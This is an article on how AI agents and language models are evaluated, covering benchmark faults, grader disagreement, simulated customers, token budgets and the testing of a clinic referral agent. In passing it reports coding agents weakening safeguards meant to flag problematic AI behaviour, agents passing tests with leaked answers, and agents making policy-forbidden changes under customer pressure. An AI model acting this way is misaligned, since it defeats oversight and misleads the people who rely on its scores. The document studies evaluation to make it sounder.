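Errors can also be correlated across tasks. A refund agent that misreads one clause of the return policy will make the same mistake with every customer the clause applies to. If the test set includes no such customer, testing will not reveal the mistake.

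### Success rates of 79% and 25% in one company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often coding agents inside the company complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates for October of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

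These figures suggest that errors are not both independent and permanent. If they were, doubling the length of a task would roughly square the success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%. The agents may have repaired some of their errors, or the errors may have clustered in certain tasks. Researchers may also have given the agents long tasks only when they expected success.

Success differed much more by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The 25% applies only to that kind of programming, although Udinmwen (2026) describes it more broadly as stumbling on "core software engineering" in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

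No single number can represent both results. If a share w of a company's tasks is monitoring and the rest is serving code, the overall success rate is

w × 79% + (1 − w) × 25%

The agents' overall score is 74% at a company where nine in ten tasks are monitoring and 30% at a company where one in ten is, even if the agents do each kind of work equally well at both. A sepsis model's score also depends on the mix of patients, but a hospital can describe its patients before it installs the model, whereas employees decide what to use a general agent for after they get it.

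The mix of tasks also affects comparisons over time. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, half the October figure, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. In the two-task example, raising the share of monitoring tasks from zero to 39% would increase the overall rate from 25% to 46% even if the agents did not improve. Better models probably account for part of the actual increase, but we cannot tell how much from these figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment, which a completion rate does not measure.

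Some outcomes are also hard to classify. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This resembles leaving out ungradable photographs when calculating an eye-screening system's accuracy. If a fifth of tasks have uncertain outcomes and half of the others succeed, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

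An agent can interfere with the way people check it, whereas a sepsis model cannot change the software that monitors it. According to an OpenAI incident report from October, mentioned by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### A narrow job restores a fixed task

A shop can still validate its refund agent. It can draw 400 past requests at random, have staff decide what the policy requires in each case, and have people play the customers. If the agent handles 380 correctly, the shop can estimate its success rate at 95%, with the same margin of error as for a prediction model. Even a long trajectory can count as one case with one outcome, so the shop doesn't need to know the success rate per step.

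The result applies to the whole deployed configuration, which, as Lin points out, includes the settings that control how the software picks each word. The model's score in another shop, with a different prompt and order database, is therefore only weak evidence about this one. The shop also has to record everything it tested, or it won't know when the result no longer applies.

Many deployed agents have narrow jobs. Four in five of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had laid out their agent's workflow in advance. But users and permissions can widen a job after the test. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong and the average wrong refund is $30, so errors cost the shop an average of $0.60 across all refunds. If the shop then lets the agent handle expensive goods and the average wrong refund rises to $300, that average cost rises to $6, even though the error rate is still 2%.

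Customers may also start asking the agent to change delivery addresses or dispute card charges. If these requests make up a tenth of the total and the agent handles 60% of them correctly, its overall success rate falls only from 95% to 91.5%. A manager who watches only the overall rate could easily miss how often the agent fails at the new requests.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call this distributional concealment, and want developers to report results separately for each kind of user, goal and setting. They cite 28 cases in which good test scores did not lead to useful results. Because the cases illustrate failures, they can't show how common the problem is. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* gives a clear example. Language models that identified symptoms in medical notes did well overall on different collections,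 but one model's sensitivity for suicidal thoughts was 1.00 on one collection and 0.80 on another.

The shop can narrow the job again by telling the agent to pass other requests to a person. The agent must then decide which requests to pass on, so the test needs to include some that it should not handle itself. Permissions set a firmer limit, because an agent without access to the address records cannot change an address even if it misunderstands its instructions.

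### Advantages that a prediction model lacks

Some causes of the lab-to-field gap should affect agents less. A team that uses an off-the-shelf language model does not train it on one site's labels, so the model cannot learn shortcuts from them, such as a hospital's billing habits or the metal tokens on its X-rays. It may have learned other shortcuts from its original training data, but these are less likely to be specific to the first site that uses it.

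Staff can also correct an agent by giving it an instruction. When Penda's tool misread the abbreviation "FGC", staff could have added a sentence to the prompt explaining it. Correcting a similar error in Epic's sepsis model would have meant changing its inputs or refitting its weights. But changing the prompt may also change how the agent handles other cases, so each correction needs a test. An organization that corrects its agent every day will never have a validation result for the version in use.

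An agent can also ask for information it lacks. A sepsis model with no lactate result has to produce a score without it, whereas an agent can request the test or ask the patient where it hurts. But an agent may not use this ability well. In the UK trial by Bean and colleagues, users often left out important symptoms, and the models frequently answered without getting the missing information.

### Do language models travel better between sites?

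Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested language models at more than one site, but mostly on prediction and classification, which are closer to the sepsis model's task than to an agent's.

In *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 48 hours of intensive-care readings into a short written summary. They wanted to remove differences in how hospitals name, time and measure things. A second model turned each summary into a list of numbers. They then trained a conventional predictor on these lists at one hospital and used it to make predictions at another.

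When predicting deaths in hospital, predictors that used the summaries had an AUROC of 0.72 at the new hospital. Predictors that used the original readings, with simple rules to fill the gaps, scored 0.50, no better than chance. A model pretrained on many kinds of numerical time series scored 0.64 or 0.69, depending on where the predictor was trained. The summaries therefore transferred best, but their score was still well below the 0.89 that the same method reached when the predictor was trained at the new hospital.

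The score of 0.50, which is no better than chance, also seems unusually poor for conventional methods. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues moved conventional models between intensive care units in Dresden and Boston in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026). AUROCs for mortality fell by about 6 to 11.5 percentage points, less than the 17 points lost with Ji's summaries, and the most complex models lost the most. The two studies used different hospitals, so they don't show that conventional models transfer better.

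Training on local records can also produce a model that works well at another hospital. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a small language model called Lang1 from web text and the records of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They tuned it for five tasks, such as predicting which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Its mean AUROC was 0.852, against 0.725 for DeepSeek R1, a general model 671 times as large that had no such tuning. In predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital, a version tuned on New York patients scored only 1.2 points below one tuned on Boston patients.

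*ClinicRealm* also found that local data helped. Untuned general models, including GPT-5, usually predicted deaths and readmissions less well than conventional models trained on all the local data. But on one of the two datasets, the best general models did very well against conventional models trained on only ten examples. A general model may therefore be most useful to a small hospital with few labelled cases.

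Some tuned language models lose more performance than others at a new site. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* tuned several models on Spanish-language psychiatric notes from one hospital and tested them on notes from another. F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV and has a maximum of 1, fell by 0.02 to 0.16 depending on the model, and larger models tended to lose less. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, tuning improved diagnostic accuracy by 16 to 19 percentage points on data from an institution that supplied no training cases.

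*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer advantage for a tuned model. The models sorted patients' online messages by what the patient wanted, such as a repeat prescription. When the researchers switched from one hospital's messages to a national platform's, a small tuned model's F1 fell from 0.68 to about 0.58, while that of Qwen2.5-7B, an untuned general model, fell from 0.585 to 0.389.

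Qwen2.5-7B did worse on the platform even though it had never learned from the first hospital and so had no home advantage to lose. The platform's messages were probably harder to sort, or the categories, which came from the first hospital, did not fit them as well. A drop between sites therefore reflects both how much the model depended on the first site and how difficult the second site's cases are. Running an untuned model at both sites gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B is also small by current standards, and a leading model might have lost less.

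Language models can transfer well to new sites, but the studies do not show that they generally transfer better than locally trained models. The losses in performance range from almost nothing to 20 points, and nobody could have predicted the loss at a particular site without testing there.

Direct evidence about agents is even more limited. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies of medical agents published since 2022. Most used public benchmarks, simulations, old records or small panels of experts, and few assessed external validity consistently. An agent moved to a new hospital also has to use different software with different permissions, which tests of notes and readings don't cover.

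### Writing down a benchmark's assumptions

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between tests and use comes less from badly designed benchmarks than from unstated assumptions. It divides these into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions concern the conversations, for example that users give all the relevant facts in one message. Developers can test them by comparing the benchmark's conversations with real ones. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that users follow the model's advice. Conversations alone can't test these, so developers need a behavioural study or a trial.

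They write the gap as a sum:

performance in use − performance on the benchmark ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + …

Each Γ is the change from dropping one assumption. They apply this to the trial by Bean and colleagues, where success means naming a relevant condition.

| Test | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | – |
| Users' own words, one message | 83% | −12 points |
| Users' own words, full conversation | 64% | −19 points |
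| Users' final answers | 34% | −30 points |

By this calculation, a better benchmark could have revealed 31 of the 61 points, and only a study of people could have revealed the other 30. This division is approximate because, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, dropping the assumptions in a different order could change the individual figures. Bean and colleagues' own figure for full conversations was about 69%, which would make the two parts 26 and 35 points, both still large.

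Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a BenchmarkCard that answers a standard set of questions. Someone who plans to use the model then notes whether each answer holds in their setting. For the trial's benchmark, the card would look roughly like this:

| Question | Benchmark | Holds for patients at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Doctors | No, patients describe their own symptoms |
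| Do the examples contain all the necessary facts? | Yes | Partly, since patients leave things out |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | No |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What does the score measure? | Whether the model's answer is correct | No, the result depends on what the patient does |

A card for the refund agent would differ because the agent makes the payment itself. Its output is the final decision, so no advice gets lost between the model and a user, but there is also nobody to catch a bad decision. The card would need questions about tools, permissions and irreversible actions that the published version does not include.

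Conversations with agents are also harder to compare, because customers respond to what the agent has just written. Conversations collected with one version therefore don't show how customers will respond to the next, and a successful comparison applies only to the configuration that produced the conversations.

Testing all these assumptions could cost too much, but Raman and colleagues argue that task assumptions need only a few samples from actual use. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 95% to 83% takes about 100 conversations of each kind, which many companies could afford, while detecting a fall to 90% takes about 430. Trials of outcomes cost far more, so Raman and colleagues suggest ranking the outcome assumptions by importance and testing only the top ones.

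Even practitioners who know that patients write differently from doctors may not know which difference matters most. In this example, moving from one message to a conversation lowered performance more than replacing the doctors' words with the patients' did. The cards are still only a proposal, and nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions.

Raman and colleagues limit their argument mainly to fields like healthcare, law and finance. They consider coding tests representative of actual use because developers can run code in an isolated environment. This gives coding benchmarks too much credit. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a study in which nearly 40% of the solutions from Copilot, a coding assistant, contained security vulnerabilities. Newer assistants may do better, but an insecure program could still pass a benchmark that checks only for the right output, and the benchmark's card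 should mention that.

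## How the test set-up changes a language model's score

A sepsis model's score depends on how researchers define sepsis and which patients they include. In a test of a language model or agent, the grader corresponds to the definition of sepsis, and the tasks and simulated users correspond to the patients. The score also depends on the settings of the run, such as how much text the model may produce before it must stop. A poor choice in any of these can make the score too high or too low.

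### Three ways to grade the same episodes

In the benchmark tau2-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of businesses such as an airline or an online shop. It has a written policy to follow and tools that can change a database. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 of these conversations, with GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it as the agents, and compared several ways of grading them:

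- The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored correct answer.
- A language model acts as a judge, reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. Companies often use this method because they have no stored answer for real requests.
- A simple program checks the moment of commitment, when the agent changes the database. It asks only whether the task called for a change and whether one happened.

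In one episode, the airline's agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge scored the episode as a success. The built-in scoring failed it because the final database was wrong, and the commitment check failed it because the agent had made a change when it should have made none.

When the judge graded the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the built-in scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the built-in scoring failed, and failed only 17 that the built-in scoring passed. Overall, the judge passed 96% of episodes and the built-in scoring passed 53%.

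Two people independently labelled 120 episodes to check whether the judge or the built-in scoring was closer to the truth. Their labels imply that the agents handled about 57% of all requests correctly, so the judge's estimate was much too high. The built-in scoring came close partly because its errors offset each other. It wrongly failed about 11% of episodes and wrongly passed about 7%.

The table shows how the graders did on the labelled episodes when the judges received full transcripts. The agents made a forbidden change in 11 of these episodes, and the labellers considered 55 fully correct.

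| Grader | Agreement with people on whether the task succeeded | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Commitment check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, did better but still accepted more than half of the forbidden changes. When its prompt included the policy, it caught all of them but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures.

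The commitment check caught all 11 forbidden changes by definition, because an episode counted as one only if the agent had changed the database when the task called for no change. It missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people faulted the agent's decision about changing data. In most of those, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong. A company using such a check also has to specify in advance which kinds of request call for a change.

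The two labellers, Im and a colleague, often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy. The results on task success are therefore more reliable than those on policy compliance, where no grader did better than a rule that always answers "compliant".

### Faulty tasks and scoring code

Built-in scoring is unreliable when the stored answers are wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In nine, the stored answer contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

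The researchers then recalculated the scores of 13 models, counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. The average score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%, since (40.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 20.8. But the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

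A faulty test can also pass an agent that has not done the task. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. In some tasks the correct response is to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. The review found faulty tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks.

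Caban suggests multiplying the shares of valid signal that the tasks, the simulated users and the grading each preserve. If these were 70%, 80% and 75%, 42% would remain (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). This usefully illustrates that errors accumulate, but it does not show whether a score is too high or too low, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Scoring code can also contain bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one in tau-bench. To work out the correct final database, the scoring function resets the database, carries out the correct actions and leaves the result in place of the agent's database. The benchmark's own software records the agent's database first, so its score is unaffected. But Chen's software scored each conversation again after it had ended, so it compared the correct database with itself.

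Under this faulty scoring, agents succeeded in 94.3% of 4,320 episodes. Chen then replayed their recorded actions on a clean database, and the success rate fell to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across agents, and a different agent ranked first.

### Simulated users

Most tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on tau-bench's retail tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. Across all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

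They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 tasks across six levels of difficulty. The researchers had set the levels by running each task five times with a simulated customer. The easiest tasks were completed in all five runs and the hardest in none.

Averaged over the six levels, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers, a rate fixed by the study design, and 45.2% of the time with US participants. At some levels the differences were larger, and they went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with participants.

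Part of the first gap may be due to chance. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), so some of the hardest tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second gap, because a task in the middle could as easily have looked too hard as too easy. But each level contained only three tasks, so a single unusual task could have had a large effect.

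The agent also served some people better than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A test with one simulated customer would not reveal these differences.

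Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and the user alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated conversations might therefore work on the agent's use of tools and neglect its handling of misunderstandings. Some of the human errors may be specific to the study, because the participants were following written instructions about invented orders, and a real customer is less likely to forget what they wanted.

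### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The wording of a question and the form of the answer can also change a score. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

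In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care. All 64 responses concerned two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it underestimates emergencies in general.

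OpenAI replied that the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The study's prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that this forced choice leaves out the more qualified advice the system might otherwise give.

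The first version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* supported OpenAI's argument. It tested five general-purpose models on 17 new cases, and natural messages raised their accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, to 70.1%. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 when it could answer freely.

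The researchers then tested six models on the original 60 cases, and the result reversed. The table gives accuracy on all 60 cases and the share of responses that were not urgent enough in the four emergency cases.

| Message and answer format | Accuracy | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
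| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The researchers have withdrawn their general claim that natural messages improve the models' performance. They now argue that the format can raise or lower the score.

Grading probably explains some of the 50%. When a patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two other language models graded this advice by converting it into a single letter, often C. When the tested models had to choose a letter themselves for the same message, they chose D every time. But the tested models wrote a new answer for each format, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of grading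 from a change in the advice itself.

Doctors also disagreed about the correct answer for the asthma case. Three doctors in the original study had labelled it an emergency, but the doctor who audited the follow-up did not agree. When the patient reported only symptoms, most responses in every format recommended something less urgent than the emergency department. A large part of the original 52% therefore depends on a disputed label.

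The follow-up tested the kind of model that underlies ChatGPT Health, not the product itself, so it cannot show how safe the product is. Newer models may also do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, though it used different cases from the follow-up.

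None of these tests let the patient reply. In the follow-up, 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. The researchers recommend a test in which the model can ask questions and receive prewritten answers. That would be closer to normal use but would still leave out the mistakes real people made in the UK trial.

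### Token budgets

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, and an agent that reaches the limit may fail even if it was making progress.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that testing with a fixed computing budget can lead evaluators to systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones. The Decoder reports that success rates rose by as much as 25% with more computing time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found substantial gains from larger token budgets on tests of cybersecurity, mathematics and other subjects. If newer models make better use of extra tokens, a test that keeps the same small budget from year to year will also understate progress.

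The setting that controls how much a model reasons can affect one model's score much more than another's. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared these settings on 161 tasks, counting only tasks that an agent passed in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3% at the lowest setting to 55.9% at the highest, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 already used its tools about 12 times per task at the lowest setting, compared with 6 times for Gemini.

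*BeyondSWE* (2026) found that coding agents that used more tokens did not reliably solve more tasks, and that repeated searches and failed repairs took up many long runs. But it compared different agents with one another, so a given agent might still do better with a larger token budget.

The right budget for a test depends on its purpose. A test of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack needs a large budget, because an attacker may be willing to spend that much. A company that can afford only a few cents per customer request should test with that limit, since a score from a larger budget would overstate how well the model will handle those requests.

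### What the model remembers between steps

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 on the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the software around the model. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, and the other summarised older material instead of cutting it off.

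Later models did far better, but the set-up still made a large difference. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while an adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the organisation's November figures. The adapted set-up also cost less for GPT-6 Astra, at $19,000 against $26,000.

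ARC Prize defends its standard set-up as a fair way to compare models from different companies. That is a good reason to keep it, although the same software may lower some models' scores more than others'. The adapted score is more useful to a developer who plans to run GPT-6.2 Astra with its reasoning preserved, because it comes from a configuration closer to theirs.

### What trajectories add to a success rate

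A success rate does not show how an agent succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found the answers to security tests in online blogs, or copied a fix from a later version of the code they were supposed to repair. Those successes are weak evidence of how well agents would do on work for which no answer exists yet.

Trajectories can also show why an agent failed and how much harm the failure would cause. In a success rate, failing to find an order counts the same as charging a customer twice the correct amount. On tau-bench's airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when simulated customers pressed for something the policy did not allow.

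Some causes are easy to fix once found. Im tested a safeguard in which a second model checked each database change before the agent made it. In one conversation, the safeguard rejected a legitimate order change five times and then ended the session. The trajectory showed that the checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message, but the order's status began at character 950.

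Developers use tests to predict how an agent will do on future tasks, and a success that depended on a leaked answer is a poor guide to those. This is a reply to the objection that only results matter to a customer. A more serious objection is that people cannot read every trajectory, and language models make mistakes when they read them, as Im's judges did. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than completing the task. They recommend giving the model precise criteria and comparing its answers with human labels.

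Reading a small random sample of episodes is enough to find common problems, but rare failures require an automatic check of every episode, such as a search for all cancellations. Without safeguards, the agents in Im's study made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. If episodes were independent, someone who read 30 airline episodes would have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one forbidden change, but someone who read 30 retail episodes would have only about a 21% chance.

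The records can also be wrong. Chen cites an audit of 2,334 airline trajectories in a public archive. In 1,523 of them, the scoring code had added correct actions to the end of the record. In 58 of these, the record showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent had used no tools.

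## Testing an agent where it will work

Medical researchers have a standard order for testing a prediction model before it affects patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages: internal validation, external validation, silent testing, a small study with clinicians, a randomized trial, and monitoring after launch. A clinic can follow much the same order for an agent, but it has to add several things because an agent's actions affect the inputs it receives next.

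Suppose a primary care clinic makes 20 referrals a week and uses an agent to process them. Once a clinician decides that a patient needs a specialist, the agent reads the record, drafts a letter, attaches the relevant results and files the request in the hospital's booking system.

### Define the job and fix the configuration

As with a prediction model, the clinic starts by writing down which patients the system is for and what counts as a correct result. It might exclude children, patients with suspected cancer and anyone who needs an appointment within 48 hours. The agent has to recognise these cases and pass them to a person, so the tests must include some of them. The clinic should also rank the possible failures in advance, because filing a request for the wrong patient is much worse than leaving out an old blood test.

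A clinic testing an agent has to freeze the whole deployed configuration, including settings that look minor, whereas a prediction model's developers only have to freeze its formula and inputs. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of agents in online consultations, raising Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning setting from "high" to "max" increased its overall pass rate from 17.5% to 21.1%. Its score for using tools rose from 54.9 to 67.6, but its score for clinical decisions fell from 37.4 to 33.4. Each figure averages only three trials, but a clinic that changed this setting after testing could get worse decisions from the same model.

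The software around an agent also affects how well it performs. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) tested eight agents in three medical environments, with and without added software that tracks an agent's progress and checks its actions. The model, prompt, tools and budget stayed the same. With the added software, the share of tasks that an agent could solve within three attempts rose in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and environment.

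### Replay past cases

The clinic next draws a random sample of its past referrals and has the agent handle them in a copy of the record system. Each record should look as it did just before the referral. If it still contains the specialist's reply, the agent can infer the request from it, much as Epic's sepsis model could infer sepsis from antibiotic orders. Past referrals can also be wrong, so clinicians who did not make them should decide what a correct request would contain.

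Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, *PhysicianBench*, at Stanford. They adapted 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had sent a specialist a written question. The agents worked with de-identified patient records, in which the researchers had shifted dates and altered some values. Each run started with a fresh copy of the record system, so one run could not affect the next. The agents could search the record, order tests, prescribe drugs and make referrals.

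A test of a prediction model compares one output with one label. Liu and colleagues instead divided their agent tasks into 670 checkpoints, covering the data an agent retrieved, its reasoning, its actions and its notes. Programs checked whether the right orders were in the record system at the end, and a language model graded most of the written reasoning. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at an action, it was most often because the agent had described the correct order in its note but never filed it, an error that a grader reading only the note would have missed.

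The referral agent could make the same mistake by writing an excellent letter and never sending it. A program can check whether the request exists, names the right patient and has the right urgency, but assessing the letter's quality takes judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as graders. In those that compared the models with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. The clinic would therefore need clinicians to grade a sample of its own letters before relying on a model to grade the rest.

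A prediction model usually gives the same output for the same case, but an agent may not. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models, completed 46% of tasks on an average attempt but only 28% on all three. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 10% on all three (0.463³). The agent was therefore fairly consistent on some tasks and unreliable on others, and a single run per task would not have shown which were which.

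These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But getting every part of a task right is still hard. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4% of 333 tasks when a pass required the correct diagnosis, all the necessary actions and all the essential questions.

Published results cannot substitute for a replay on the clinic's own cases, partly because few of them involve real patients. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 systematic review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, which found that only 5% used data from real patient care. The review's search ended in early 2024, so the share may have risen since.

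### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the agent handles 300 past referrals without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A failure rate above 1% is still possible, but it would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

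Small demonstrations therefore provide little evidence of safety. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system at a Japanese university hospital. Its developers ran five scenarios once each on synthetic data, and checked the transcription of a referral letter against the original. Even if an agent succeeded in five out of five independent runs, its failure rate could be as high as 45% (calculated with the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so few runs).

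The bound also gets weaker if the runs are correlated. Running 60 cases five times each gives 300 runs, but if the agent always does the same thing with the same case, the clinic has learned about only 60 cases. A standard approximation for groups of m runs is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result).

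| 300 clean runs | Correlation | Effective runs | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated cases, one run each | 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 60 cases, five runs each | 0.5 | 100 | 3% |
| 60 cases, five runs each | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 30 cases from each of ten clinicians, one run each | 0.1 | 77 | 4% |

GPT-5.5's results on PhysicianBench imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 between runs of the same task, although the correlation might be different for rare failures on routine referrals. The last row shows that even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. For example, one clinician may use an abbreviation that the agent misreads in every record.

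To support a low bound, the clinic should therefore spend most of its runs on different cases. It can repeat perhaps 50 of them several times to see how consistent the agent is.

The 1% bound also applies only to the overall mix of cases. If 15 of the 300 patients needed an interpreter and all 15 of their runs were clean, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 18%. And if the grader detects only half of all failures, the overall bound doubles to 2%.

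### Run silently with a stand-in for actions

Silent testing can reveal missing data and slow responses for an agent, as it can for a prediction model. In the kidney study, Kwong and colleagues also measured how long a prediction took (less than a minute). The clinic can time the agent's runs too, and should also record what each one costs.

But a sepsis model is finished once it produces a score, whereas the referral agent still has to file a request and deal with the response. If the clinic blocks filing, the agent gets an error message and may try again or give up. The test then shows how the agent handles a blocked system rather than how it would handle a referral in normal use.

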